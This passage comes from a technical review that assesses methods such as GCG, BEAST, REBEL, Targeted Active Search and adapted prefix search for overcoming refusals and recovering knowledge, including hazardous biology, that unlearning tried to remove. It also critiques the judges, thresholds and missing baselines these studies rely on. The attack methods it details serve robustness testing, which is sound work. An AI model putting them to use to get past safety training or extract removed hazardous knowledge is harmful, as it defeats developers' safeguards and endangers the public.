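Ciosek and colleagues predict the gradient instead. They first ran ordinary GCG on 80 requests, saved the strings from every step and made small random variations of them, for a total of 16,640 examples. For each, they recorded the real gradient and the model's activations in one middle layer, then fitted a linear formula to predict the gradient from the activations. During a new attack, a forward pass supplies the activations, and the search uses the predicted gradient to make GCG's shortlist. Forward passes then score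 the shortlisted swaps as before.

With predicted gradients, the attack success rates were 50.9% and 69.0% on Qwen2.5 and 19.4% and 21.0% on Llama 2, in the order of the earlier table. These rates match those with exact gradients to within the margin of error, and the search processed 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second. The predictions did not have to be accurate, because they only produced a shortlist and the search used forward passes to make the final choice. In separate experiments on embeddings, the cosine similarity between predicted and real gradients was only 0.33 to 0.43, where 1 means the same direction.

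This method suits someone who attacks one model thousands of times, because each new model needs a new formula. In one of the embedding experiments, fitting the formula took 159 to 260 seconds, and the time saved made up for that only after about 1,300 to 2,100 prompts. If a model's gradients are uninformative after unlearning, a formula fitted to them would presumably be uninformative too.

### Speed and success at a given budget

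In 2024, Sadasivan and colleagues reported that BEAST, a gradient-free search, ran 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks. With one minute per request on a single GPU, it got past Vicuna-7B's refusals on 89% of requests, compared with 46% for the best competing attack under the same limit. A gradient-based attack took over an hour to reach 70%. BEAST's rate rose from 66% after 10 seconds to 98% after 2.65 minutes.

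BEAST's speed advantage over GCG probably comes mostly from scoring fewer strings. With a beam of 7 and 25 tokens, the reduced settings that Howe and colleagues chose, it scores about 1,200 strings, whereas the original GCG experiments scored 256,000. Sadasivan and colleagues attribute the speed to the absence of gradients, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Ciosek and colleagues gained at most a factor of three by removing the gradient computation from GCG. The success criterion was also lenient, since it only checked the replies for stock refusal phrases. This check would be useless for an unlearned model, which may give wrong answers without refusing.

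Skapars and Manino gave several methods the same computing time. They wanted the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to show an unwanted behaviour, encouragement of self-harm, in simulated conversations. A second language model, the auditor, plays the user and also rates how strongly the behaviour appears. The figures are average ratings as a percentage of the maximum, over 100 scenarios:

| Method | Average rating |
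|---|---|
| One ordinary conversation (less computing time) | 23.5% |
| BEAST | 31.7% |
| Mutation buffer | 33.5% |
| Best of eight ordinary conversations | 51.0% |
| Auditor revises its approach after each conversation | 66.2% |

Token search did worse than eight ordinary attempts, but the comparison favours repetition. Repetition selects from its eight conversations using the same ratings that the table reports, while BEAST and the mutation buffer each produce one conversation and optimise the probability of a scripted reply. The searches were also very small, with the mutation buffer scoring fewer than a hundred strings per message. When time is this short, ordinary attempts are a better use of it, but it is unclear whether that still holds after tens of thousands of strings. Skapars and Manino also caution that changing most settings of the two searches affected the result less than changing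 the random seed, so a comparison based on a single run can easily mislead.

Their most effective single technique, LogitTilt, changes how the model's tokens are picked instead of searching for a prompt. At each token of the reply, it adds the model's usual log-probabilities to a weighted set from the same model under instructions to show the behaviour. This raised the average rating to 99.5%. The result shows that the model gives such replies some probability, but a tester who uses LogitTilt has to control how the software picks tokens. In six combinations of model and behaviour, ordinary sampling took between 11 and 898 samples to match one LogitTilt sample, with a median of 48.5.

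None of these studies isolates how much the gradient helps. That would require running GCG and one-position random search on the same model, with the same starting strings, target output and number of forward passes. Ciosek and colleagues state that their random control is not GCG with random proposals. The tasks are also a poor match for unlearning, because the studies flipped classifier labels, overcame refusals or drew out a behaviour, and none required the model to produce a fact that someone had tried to remove.

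### Choosing a search

GCG is the natural starting point for a tester who has the weights, because its gradient takes little compute compared with the forward passes and usually improves the proposals. A gradient-free search is still worth running as well. After He and colleagues trained the Qwen classifier to resist attacks, RandomToken succeeded on 38% of examples and GCG on 26%, although GCG had more than twice as many forward passes. He and colleagues suggest that the random strings exploited a bias towards one label that GCG had not fully exposed. Unlearning, like this training against attacks, alters a model after its original training, and the case for a second search is strongest after RMU, which can leave gradients uninformative.

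If the tester can see the probability of the target output but not the weights, one-position random search is the easiest method to run and check. It works at a fixed length and needs no second model. Beam search is good for short searches, particularly for suffixes, because it proposes plausible continuations from the first round. The mutation buffer is better when the right length is unknown, or when beam search has stopped improving because of tokens near the beginning. Genetic search has more settings, but it is worth using when the tester already has several partly successful prefixes that might combine.

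When a search has only the model's text output and a single question to work with, RandomToken is almost the only one of these methods that can still be used, and it is unlikely to succeed on an open question. A language model that reads the failed replies and rewrites the prompt can use much more of that text than RandomToken does.

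## How do language models search for readable prompts?

A language model can replace the random swaps in a token search. Given the current prompt and its score, it writes a new prompt that might score better. Its prompts are ordinary sentences, so the search covers only a tiny part of the space of token strings, but the target model can make sense of most strings in that part. For open questions, the search needs only the text of the target model's replies, because another language model can give each reply a graded score. The search may change the whole question, so it produces rewordings rather than adversarial prefixes. This freedom makes the search powerful but also makes a success harder to interpret.

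### REBEL's loop

REBEL, which Rybak and colleagues released in February 2026, uses three models. The target is the unlearned model. A rewriting model, which they call the hacker, produces new versions of a prompt, and a judge model compares each reply with the correct answer and gives it a leakage score from 0 to 1. The rewriting model and the judge are both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model. For an open question about a TOFU author, the search goes as follows:

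1. Put the original question to the target. If the judge finds a leak in the reply, count a success and stop.
2. Have the rewriting model produce 1,500 versions of the question.
3. Put each version to the target and have the judge score each reply. Stop at the first leak.
4. Keep the 20 prompts with the highest scores, and have the rewriting model produce 80 new versions of each.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with smaller numbers until a reply leaks or five rounds are over.

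| Round | Prompts to rewrite | Versions of each | Prompts tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 12 | 50 | 600 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | | | 4,220 |

Each prompt takes one output from each of the three models, so a question that never produces a leak requires about 12,700 outputs. For 400 questions, the search tries at most 1.7 million prompts on one unlearned model.

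This is a genetic search without crossover, in which lower-scoring prompts get larger mutations. The rewriting model receives the prompt to improve, its score, the original question and the correct answer. If the score is below 0.3, the model should try a quite different approach, such as a fictional framing. Between 0.3 and 0.8, it should keep the idea and rephrase it, and above 0.8 it should only polish the wording.

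The judge gives a score and a yes-or-no verdict, but only the verdict decides success. For a yes, its instructions require a person's name to appear in full, a one-word answer to appear exactly, and a longer answer to appear as the exact phrase or a very close paraphrase. In doubtful cases, the judge is instructed to answer no. When Rybak and colleagues checked its work by hand, they counted replies scoring 0.95 or more as leaks, but not replies scoring around 0.80.

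Multiple-choice questions need no judge, because the search succeeds as soon as the correct letter becomes more probable than the other three.

### What REBEL recovered

Rybak and colleagues compare REBEL with the plain question and with repeated sampling, which draws up to 1,000 random replies without changing the prompt in response to any of them. The TOFU figures below cover 400 questions put to 1-billion-parameter Llama models, and the WMDP figures cover 100 biology questions put to 8-billion-parameter ones. All are attack success rates in per cent:

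| Unlearning method | TOFU: plain question | TOFU: 1,000 samples | TOFU: REBEL | WMDP: plain question | WMDP: 1,000 samples | WMDP: REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| IdkDPO | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| IdkNLL (plain "I don't know" training) | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| GradDiff (gradient difference) | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 21 | 24 | 31 |

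On TOFU, REBEL also raised the rate on an RMU model from 0.25% to 16.5%. This is some support for running a gradient-free search after RMU, although the comparison did not include GCG.

REBEL's lead over sampling could come from the judge's feedback, from its larger number of tries, or from both. REBEL is allowed 4,220 replies per question and sampling only 1,000. On the SimNPO model, doubling the samples from 500 to 1,000 raised sampling's rate from 41.25% to 45.25%. If the rate kept rising by four points per doubling, 4,220 samples would reach about 53%, closing roughly half of the gap to REBEL's 60%. On the IdkDPO model, the same doubling added only a quarter of a point, so more samples would probably not have reached REBEL's 22%. A model trained to say "I don't know" keeps giving that answer when the question is repeated, so changing the question draws out more information.

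It is less clear how much the feedback contributes. Rybak and colleagues tried three schedules on 200 TOFU questions with a SimNPO model. The schedule with many versions and few rounds recovered 47.5%, the one with few versions and many rounds recovered 51.0%, and one in between recovered 42.0%. Most of the successes came in the early rounds, when the search had little feedback to build on. The obvious missing comparison is 4,220 rewrites of the original question with no selection.

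The methods also rank differently on the two benchmarks. NPO leaks more than SimNPO on WMDP (60% against 33%) but less on TOFU (36.25% against 60%). With 100 questions on WMDP and 400 on TOFU, neither gap looks like chance. But the benchmarks use target models of different sizes and different criteria for success. The models also learned the WMDP knowledge in their original training, but the TOFU facts in a short additional training run. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of which method to trust on other content.

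The usual measures also did not predict REBEL's results. The SimNPO model gave the true TOFU answers an average probability of 0.06, compared with 0.29 for the NPO model, yet it leaked more. The IdkNLL model still gave them 0.55, the highest of the six methods measured, but leaked on only 22% of questions. Its training apparently left much of the content in place, so 22% probably underestimates how much remains.

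### The rewriting model has the answer

For the other models the risk is the opposite, because the rewriting model is given the correct answer and could include it in the new prompt. For open questions, Rybak and colleagues instruct the rewriting model not to put the true answer, or direct parts of it, into the new prompt. The appendix that prints these instructions describes no filter to check whether the model follows this rule. The judge would not catch a violation either, since it receives the original question and the reply but never the rewritten prompt.

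One of the printed examples breaks the rule. The question is where the invented author Hina Ameen grew up and how that influenced her writing, and the correct answer includes Karachi and an understanding of geology. The SimNPO model's first reply named Karachi, but the judge gave it only 0.20. Both later prompts mention Karachi and geology, and the scores rise to 0.60 and then 0.95. Rybak and colleagues present this as a case where the loop made up for the judge's underestimate. The model did name Karachi unaided, so some knowledge had survived the unlearning. But the geology came from the prompt, so the example shows information injection (counting knowledge supplied by the test as the model's own) as much as recovery.

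Subtler hints do not break the rule. The IdkNLL model declined to name the genre of another invented author, whose speciality is Star Wars. The successful rewrite asked for a universe instead of a genre, and a model that had not been trained on anything about the author might well answer "Star Wars". For an author whose novels are set in South Asia, the successful prompt asked for a region and gave his name, Rajeev Majumdar, which itself suggests the answer.

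The instructions for multiple-choice questions forbid printing the options but have no rule against including the answer. They tell the rewriting model to argue against the strongest wrong option and, in close cases, to add keywords unique to the correct one. If a question contains a word that fits only one option, the target can choose that option without any knowledge of biology. Some rewrites also change the question's meaning. Of the three WMDP examples in the appendix, one adds absolute qualifiers to a question about feasibility, which may change the best answer, and another introduces a specific mechanism that was not in the original.

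### One success in thousands

A question counts as recovered if any one of up to 4,220 prompts succeeds. This rule is very easy to satisfy for multiple choice, because a model that guessed at random on each prompt would almost always pick the right letter within a few dozen prompts. The 93% for IdkNLL could therefore come from a model whose choice of letter changes easily with the wording.

The low scores are just as ambiguous. The SimNPO model answered 22% of the questions correctly both when asked directly and after 100 samples per question. A model that almost always picks the same letter would produce this result, and in the two SimNPO examples that Rybak and colleagues print, the model gives option B probabilities of 0.85 and 0.82 before any rewriting. REBEL may have reached only 33% because the model's preference for one letter was hard to shift, regardless of what the model still knew.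 A tester could check this by running the same search towards a randomly chosen wrong letter. If that search succeeded almost as often, the score would measure how easily the search can change the model's choice of letter.

Open questions leave less room for guessing, but thousands of tries multiply the judge's mistakes. Suppose that the judge wrongly finds a leak in one reply out of 10,000. The chance of at least one such mistake in 4,220 replies is

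1 − 0.9999⁴²²⁰ ≈ 0.34

so about a third of the questions would count as recovered from a model that had forgotten everything. The real error rate must be lower than that on replies to the plain questions, since at one in 10,000 the GradDiff model would have shown leaks on nearly 10% of questions after 1,000 samples, rather than 1.75%. But that model's printed reply to a plain question is a string of blank lines, which a judge can hardly mistake for an answer. Rewritten prompts draw out fluent and specific replies, and those are easier to misjudge.

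Rybak and colleagues checked replies by hand and report no false positives at high scores, but they don't say how many replies they read. Elsewhere they describe a false positive. The model was asked about an author's next book and invented a title. The judge labeled the reply a leak, although the correct answer was that no public information exists.

Running REBEL on a model retrained without the forgotten data would settle most of these doubts. Anything it "recovered" there would come from hints, guesses or the judge's errors, so a tester could subtract that recovery rate from the unlearned model's. Neither the main text nor the appendices report such a test, though for TOFU it would need only a short training run on a model with 1 billion parameters.

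The baseline need not be zero even without rewriting. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), the source of REBEL's sampling baseline, includes replies to a question about a BBC article, which asks what number replaced bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The correct answer is 669. The retrained model gave irrelevant codes under greedy decoding, but at least one of its 64 random samples gave 669. It had presumably guessed a number close to the one in the question. The test would have counted the same reply from an unlearned model as a leak.

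REBEL's best evidence therefore comes from TOFU, where the methods start near zero and the answers are often too specific to guess. Some of the 22% and 60% is real, but nobody can tell how much without the control.

### How the threshold moves the success rate

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) adapted REBEL's loop to use eight families of prompts: role play, claims of authority, fake system instructions, direct requests, hypothetical framings, multiple choice, step-by-step reasoning and text completion. The target was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned two TOFU authors. The researchers tested each unlearning method on all 320 combinations of the eight families and 40 questions about those authors. When an attempt failed, a rewriting model revised the prompt and tried again. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model trained further on TOFU.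 The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the judge scored it above 0.2, so the success rate depends on that threshold.

The average success rates were 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO (which trains the model towards plausible alternative answers) and 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the base model. On their own, these rates would suggest that unlearning had achieved almost nothing, but TOFU's own statistical comparison with a retrained model gave the four methods between 0.765 and 0.999, where values near 1 mean no detectable difference.

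These rates are higher than REBEL's, although the search was far smaller. REBEL needed thousands of prompts per question to reach 60% on its SimNPO model, while a single prompt family here averaged 74.7%. Direct requests, which add little more than an instruction to answer from training data, succeeded on 77.5% to 82.5% of questions. The models and forget sets differ, but the looser threshold probably explains much of the gap.

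Gupta and colleagues provide the means to check. They had one annotator label ten replies without seeing the scores, and they print all ten. The annotator found the right information, wholly or in part, in six. Recounting the ten at other thresholds gives:

| Score must exceed | Replies counted as leaks | Correct by human label | Real leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
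| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The success rate on the same ten replies falls from 70% to 10% as the threshold rises. Gupta and colleagues picked these replies for variety, so none of these figures estimates the rate in the whole study. Three of the ten scores lie between 0.19 and 0.22, so a small change in the threshold would change whether each counts as a success.

Raising the threshold to REBEL's level would not fix the measure, because this judge often scores wrong replies above correct ones. Asked about the occupations of an author's parents, the SimNPO model made up an architect and a journalist. That reply scored 0.739, although the correct answer is a florist and a game developer. Three replies that repeated the correct answer word for word scored 0.646, 0.629 and 0.412, so any threshold that accepts all three also accepts the made-up answer.

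Word overlap may explain the invented parents' high score. Across all 1,280 replies, the judge's scores correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.924, which Gupta and colleagues take as support for the judge. But wrong answers can share much of their wording with right ones, as shown by Llama 2's ROUGE-L score before any training on the TOFU authors. If the judge largely measures overlap, a model never trained on those authors might often score above 0.2.

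The only score above 0.8 in the audit went to a reply that said an author was male, which a model could guess. The main example of recovery is the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and a model could guess the answer, Kuwait City, from the name. Here too, there is no attack on a retrained model, even though the statistical comparison relies on one.

A weak measure can also miss leaks. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked the models without any adversarial framing. Only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks, which here meant a ROUGE-L above 0.3. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The low overall rate may be due more to the scoring than to forgetting. If the models replied in the language of the question and the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no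 words with its reference.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a measure that does not require choosing a threshold. It takes the highest score among k replies to each question and averages these scores over the questions, which is the same as averaging the success rate over every threshold from 0 to 1. If the highest scores for two questions are 0.9 and 0.3, the measure is 0.6, whereas the success rate is 100% at a threshold of 0.2 and zero at 0.95. The average still depends on the judge, and taking the maximum favours replies that the judge overrates. For a test that reports a single rate, the more useful safeguards are to fix the threshold in advance against a good number of human labels and to apply the same judge to a retrained model.

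### Recovering the questions themselves

REBEL and its successor both start from a list of forgotten questions and their answers. An outsider usually has neither, and may care more about finding out what a developer removed than about recovering it. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that the list itself can leak. Its example is a clinical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers ordinary questions about the patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the link.

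Their method, Targeted Active Search (TAS), sees only the model's text. It also needs a collection of retained prompts, meaning questions that the developer did not remove, and it assumes that the forgotten person appears somewhere among them. The search has four stages:

1. Take the names out of the retained prompts to get a list of candidates and a list of templates, such as "Where was ___ born?"
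2. Spend up to 20% of the query budget on a broad spread of names and templates. Score each reply by how closely it resembles a refusal, using a list of stock phrases and a measure of similarity in meaning.
3. Spend most of the rest on the names and templates that look most promising.
4. Use the last 10% to ask about each leading candidate equally often, and look for the largest gap in their refusal rates. Then put the names above the gap into all the templates and report the questions that the model refuses.

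Stage 3 uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to divide a budget between promising options and untested ones. Each name has a probability distribution for how likely it is to be the forgotten one, which starts flat with a mean of one half. Because refusals are rare, each counts four times as much as an ordinary reply. In the one-name case, a single refusal moves the mean to about 5/6, and a single ordinary reply moves it to 1/3. At each step the search draws a random value from every distribution and asks about the name with the highest value. A name with little evidence has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes chosen, while a name with many ordinary replies almost never is. Templates have distributions too, and a template that gets refusals for every name is given less weight.

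Au and colleagues tested three unlearning methods (DPO, NPO and LUNAR) on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. LUNAR redirects a model's activations towards those of "I don't know" replies. In the main experiments, each model was trained to forget one entity or, for PISTOL, a benchmark about relations, one ordered pair of entities. In DUSK, another benchmark, the forget and retain sets overlap.

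| Benchmark | Query budget | Forgotten entity found | Forgotten questions recovered | Reported questions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 500 | 100% | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| PISTOL | 1,000 | 100% | 95.4% | 65.8% |
| TOFU | 5,000 | 100% | 87.3% | 57.6% |

A question counts as recovered if a judge model decides it shares a topic with a forgotten one, even if the wording differs. About a third or more of the reported questions are false alarms, because the models also refuse some questions close to the forgotten ones. These refusals also cause errors in a simpler search that asks every possible question. On PISTOL, that search identified the right pair in only 88.9% of runs, despite using 18 times as many queries.

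Most of the query saving reported for TAS on TOFU comes from merging similar templates before the search. With early stopping, TAS needed 2,488 queries on average, which Au and colleagues report as 99.7% fewer than the 804,138 needed for an exhaustive search. That exhaustive search would combine 223 names with 3,606 templates, most of them rewordings of one another. TAS first uses a language model to merge the templates into 74, then keeps the 30 that have short factual answers. An exhaustive search over those 30 would take 6,690 queries. The adaptive search also helps, because with all 3,606 templates and 5,000 queries it still found the right author every time on the two Llama models, though only half the time on Gemma.

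TAS doesn't need the forgotten answer to survive in the weights. If a model had lost the fact entirely but refused to talk about it, TAS could identify what was removed just as easily. Measures of forgetting therefore don't predict how many of the forgotten questions TAS can recover. On PISTOL, the NPO models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet TAS recovered 96.1% of the questions. It recovered fewer from LUNAR models, averaging 78.0% over the three benchmarks, compared with 94.3% for NPO and 96.6% for DPO.

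To hide the removal, a model would have to answer questions about the forgotten data as a retrained model does. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) uses a retrained model as its reference and tests whether an outsider could tell replies about forgotten data from other replies. Of eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, only four clearly pass. NPO is one of the four, so passing this test may not protect a model against a search that gathers evidence over thousands of queries. The paper's remedy has the base model draft each reply and rejects drafts that are much less probable under the unlearned model. This can hide the trace of removal, but it keeps a model with all the forgotten content in use behind a filter.

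TAS searches for refusals, so it finds little when a model makes up an answer instead, as a retrained model often would. It also has trouble determining how many entities a model has forgotten. When the models had forgotten two entities, the search always ranked both at the top of its list, but for one pair of TOFU authors it reported exactly two names in only four of nine runs and recovered 59% of the questions.

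## What have optimised token strings recovered from unlearned models?

A token string has an advantage over REBEL's rewordings as a test because a tester can put the same string in front of a thousand questions without changing the questions. Most of the results below come from GCG and its variants. RMU is the most instructive case because the ordinary search failed on it and an adapted one succeeded.

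### Why standard GCG failed on RMU

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, cites two earlier papers, one by Li and colleagues, that found GCG ineffective against RMU. To find out why, Łucki and colleagues first chatted with the public RMU version of Zephyr. When they asked how to protect themselves from bacteria, the model began with sound advice on washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", and soon produced only repeated fragments. A single word in the harmless question had set off the noise. They suspect the reply then introduces more such words, which add more noise.

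They also measured the activations for each token of a sample question just after layer 7, the last layer that RMU changes. Before the first sensitive word, the activations differed from one another as they do in the base model. From that word on, almost all were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities above 0.8, so the noise continues for the rest of the text once a sensitive word triggers it.

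A suffix fails here because it comes after the question, and later tokens cannot change the noisy activations the model has already computed for the question.

GCG's usual target, an affirmative opening, doesn't help either. Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU model a question and the start of a correct answer, and it still produced gibberish, however much of the answer they supplied. The gradients of RMU models may also be uninformative, so a failed GCG run is weak evidence of what knowledge such a model retains.

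### A search adapted to unlearning

Łucki and colleagues built their search on FLRT, the method from which the mutation buffer comes. It combines GCG's swaps with steps like those of BEAST, which need no gradient and let the string change length. Their version works as follows:

1. Place the string before the question, where it can affect how the model processes the sensitive words. Use at least 100 tokens.
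2. Have the base model write an answer. Its first 10 tokens become the target output, and the next 25 serve to compare activations.
3. Run the unlearned model and the base model on the same text, prefix included. Score the prefix by the probability of the target output and by the distance between the two models' activations.
4. Change the prefix to improve the score, and repeat.
5. Begin with an easy question, then use the resulting prefix as the starting point for harder ones.

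The distance in step 3 is

D = average of ‖Uₗ(tᵢ) − Bₗ(tᵢ)‖²

where Uₗ(tᵢ) and Bₗ(tᵢ) are the activations of the unlearned and the base model for token i at layer l, and the average runs over the chosen tokens and layers. For RMU, the search compares only layers 5 to 7, which the unlearning altered. It also starts comparing at the question instead of the answer, and gives early tokens up to twice the weight of late ones, because the noise has to be stopped before it starts.

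In the original FLRT, the comparison model reads the request without the string, so its activations are a fixed target. Łucki and colleagues got much better results when both models read the string. D then rewards any prefix that makes the unlearned model compute what the base model computes, whether or not the answer is right. But the tester needs the base model's weights, or those of an equivalent model made by fine-tuning the unlearned model to reverse the unlearning.

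They optimised each prefix on six WMDP questions that the base model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. Besides RMU and NPO, they attacked a version of Zephyr that preference training (DPO) had taught to refuse questions on the same subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Gap closed" is the gain from the prefix divided by the distance between the altered model and the base model:

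| Model | Biology: no prefix | Biology: prefix | Gap closed | Cybersecurity: no prefix | Cybersecurity: prefix | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 53.9 | 70% | 27.7 | 35.3 | 51% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 46.0 | 47% | 32.7 | 37.0 | 43% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9 | 49.0 | 58% | 33.5 | 36.7 | 35% |
| Base model | 64.4 | | | 42.6 | | |

Overfitting can't explain the biology result for RMU. With the prefix, the model answered about 300 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, and the search used only six. Łucki and colleagues mention 24 prefixes for RMU with varying scores. If they reported the best of these, the selection would have inflated the result, but probably by less than three points, given the number of questions. The cybersecurity results are weaker evidence because the base model scores only 42.6%. For the refusal-trained model, the gain is about 64 of 1,987 questions.

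The prefixes worked about as well on the two unlearned models as on the one trained to refuse. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, as refusal training does, but this is disputable because multiple-choice accuracy can rise for other reasons. They see signs of deeper removal in NPO, because the prefixes recovered less of its biology knowledge than of RMU's. But the NPO model had also lost more general ability, scoring 52.1% on MMLU compared with 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the base model. Some of its missing biology knowledge may therefore be due to general damage that no prefix could repair.

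The prompt's format also matters. One string brought accuracy to 51.4% when the question was inside the usual chat markers, but only to 31.2% without them. A tester who tried only the format without markers might have reported that the search failed.

### Right letters and wrong sentences

All these scores are based on the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Its written answers were much less reliable. Łucki and colleagues found it fairly easy to get a prefix that made the RMU model answer WMDP questions in coherent sentences, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

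With each of the 24 prefixes, the RMU model wrote 50 tokens after each question, and the base model was used to measure how natural the text was. Among prefixes with accuracy below 40%, more natural text went with higher accuracy. Above 40%, this relation did not hold. In the chat format, the prefixes with the highest accuracy did not produce the most natural text, and some that produced very natural text had poor accuracy.

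A tester who judges a prefix by whether the model "talks again" could therefore pick one that recovers little, or discard one that recovers a lot. Łucki and colleagues make the same point about automated judges and keyword checks. The 53.9% figure doesn't mean a user of the revived model would get correct explanations for half of their questions.

### Editing the question without gradients

Łucki and colleagues also ran a search on the RMU model that needs no gradient at all, though it must read activations. It makes small edits to the spelling of the question instead of adding a prefix. Inserting a space or symbol at regular intervals had barely changed accuracy. Placing the edits where the noise starts worked far better:

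1. Run the model forward on the question and read the activations after layer 7.
2. Compare each token's activations with the direction in which RMU pushes them.
3. Find the first token whose similarity to that direction exceeds a threshold. Split the token with a space, or insert a symbol if it is too short to split.
4. Repeat until no token exceeds the threshold.

Each round takes one forward pass. At a threshold of 0.5, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the base model's accuracy on the same edited questions. This is the right comparison because broken spelling makes the questions harder for the base model too.

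The effect also appeared in free text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, measures how poorly a model predicts a text. On unedited questions, the base model's continuations had about 1,600 times higher perplexity under the RMU model than under the base model. After the edits, the ratio fell to about 16.

In one respect this is better evidence than the prefix. The search doesn't use the correct answer, so it can't select edits because they favour the right letter or hint at the answer. It only removes the noise, and accuracy recovers when the noise is gone. However, every question needs its own edits, and the method is tailored to RMU, though the edited questions also raised the accuracy of the NPO and DPO models somewhat.

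The study doesn't show how the adapted GCG would perform with only its gradient-free steps, so a tester without gradients can't tell from it how much of the 53.9% to expect.

### Harry Potter on demand

In 2024, Cherepanova and Zou tested gibberish prompts on a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 60 short texts containing facts from the books and ran GCG for 1,000 steps on each to find a 20-token prompt that would make the model print it. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model printed the text exactly. The unlearned model printed 36% of the texts, compared with 66% for the original model.

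Recovering a text with an optimised string is weak evidence that the model retains it. The same search made the original Llama 2 chat model print 29% of a set of news headlines and 20% of opening sentences from corporate emails, but that does not show it had memorised the emails. Across all the experiments, the 20-token strings also contained an average of about two tokens from the text they were meant to elicit.

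The drop from 66% to 36% is more informative. With 60 texts it is too large to be chance, so unlearning did make the texts harder to force. Cherepanova and Zou also report that the average loss per token on these texts rose from 3.19 to 4.28, making a typical token about a third as probable as before. They had already found that texts to which a model assigns low probability are harder to force, and that purely random strings are almost impossible, with a success rate below 3%. Unlearning may have made the texts harder to force simply by making them less likely.

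The experiment lacks a baseline for text the model never learned, such as equally long sentences about an invented wizard. If GCG could force 36% of those too, the unlearned model would have shown no trace of the books. If it could force only 10%, much of the original 36% would probably reflect surviving knowledge.

### Suffixes found on the base model

Yuan, Jin and colleagues introduced the Dynamic Unlearning Attack in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2025) to study how much access an attacker needs. The attack uses GCG to find one suffix for many questions, with the correct answers as target outputs. They tested it on ten copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each trained with NPO to forget a different subject, such as J. K. Rowling, from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge.

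The attacker either has the unlearned model or optimises the suffix on the base model and then tries it on the unlearned one. For each case there are three levels of knowledge about the test:

| Setting | Questions used to find the suffix |
|---|---|
| Within query | The test questions themselves |
| Cross query | Other questions about the same subject, written by GPT-4 |
| Cross target | Questions about other subjects, using five further unlearned models |

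Their main claim is that the attack recovered knowledge in 55.2% of the questions without access to the unlearned model's parameters. That figure is probably an average ROUGE-L recall score rather than a share of questions. Their graph plots this average, and the models scored about 40 with no attack. The largest gain they report is 15.25 points, which would bring the score to about 55. If so, the attack improved the replies moderately, and the models would have scored most of the 55.2 without it. In their main experiments, the same base model scored 76.9 on such questions before unlearning.

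Suffixes found on the base model worked almost as well as those found on the unlearned model, and slightly better in the cross-query setting. Many unlearned models start from a base model that anyone can download, so withholding the unlearned weights may give little protection. An attacker who uses the base model still has full access to that model's weights and gradients.

The suffixes recovered less when they were optimised without the test questions or the subject, but they still beat an equal number of attack questions written by GPT-4. The cross-target results are the most convincing of the three, because a suffix optimised on other subjects can't contain hints about the one being tested.

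### Training against the attack

Yuan and colleagues also proposed a defence, Latent Adversarial Unlearning. The idea is to attack the model during unlearning and train it to forget under attack. Searching for a real suffix at every training step would take far too long, so the method changes the activations directly:

1. Run the model on a forget-set question up to an early layer (layer 4 in their main experiments).
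2. Add a vector δ to the activations there, and adjust it for six gradient steps to make the forgotten answer as probable as possible. A limit on the length of δ keeps the disturbance small.
3. With δ in place, change the model's weights to make the answer improbable again, using gradient ascent or NPO.

In symbols, the weights θ solve

max over θ of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ κ of loss(forgotten answer | θ, δ) ]

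where κ is the limit on the length of δ.

The NPO version of this method, AdvNPO, cut the Llama 3 model's score on forgotten subjects to 15.5, compared with 40.3 for ordinary NPO. On related subjects that the model should have still known, the score fell from 87.6 before unlearning to 75.1 after NPO and 63.3 after AdvNPO. Adding a retain term to AdvNPO raised the score on related subjects to 69.4, but also raised the score on forgotten subjects to 19.5.

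When Yuan and colleagues repeated their suffix attack, it raised the scores of ordinary NPO models by nearly twice as many points as those of AdvNPO models. They used the same kind of suffix and knew the test questions in advance. They did not try a search redesigned around the defence, which can change the result greatly, as the RMU case shows.

### GCG tests of newer methods

The Harry Potter, RMU and Dynamic Unlearning Attack results are early and cover only a few unlearning methods, on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many later methods were published without a comparable test. Fan and colleagues benchmarked twelve methods and list only five whose original evaluations included any attack on the model's input. They find that methods which resist such attacks also tend to resist retraining on part of the forget set, and that the family containing NPO resists this retraining better than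 the family containing RMU. The adapted GCG also recovered a smaller share of biology from NPO, which is consistent with the second finding.

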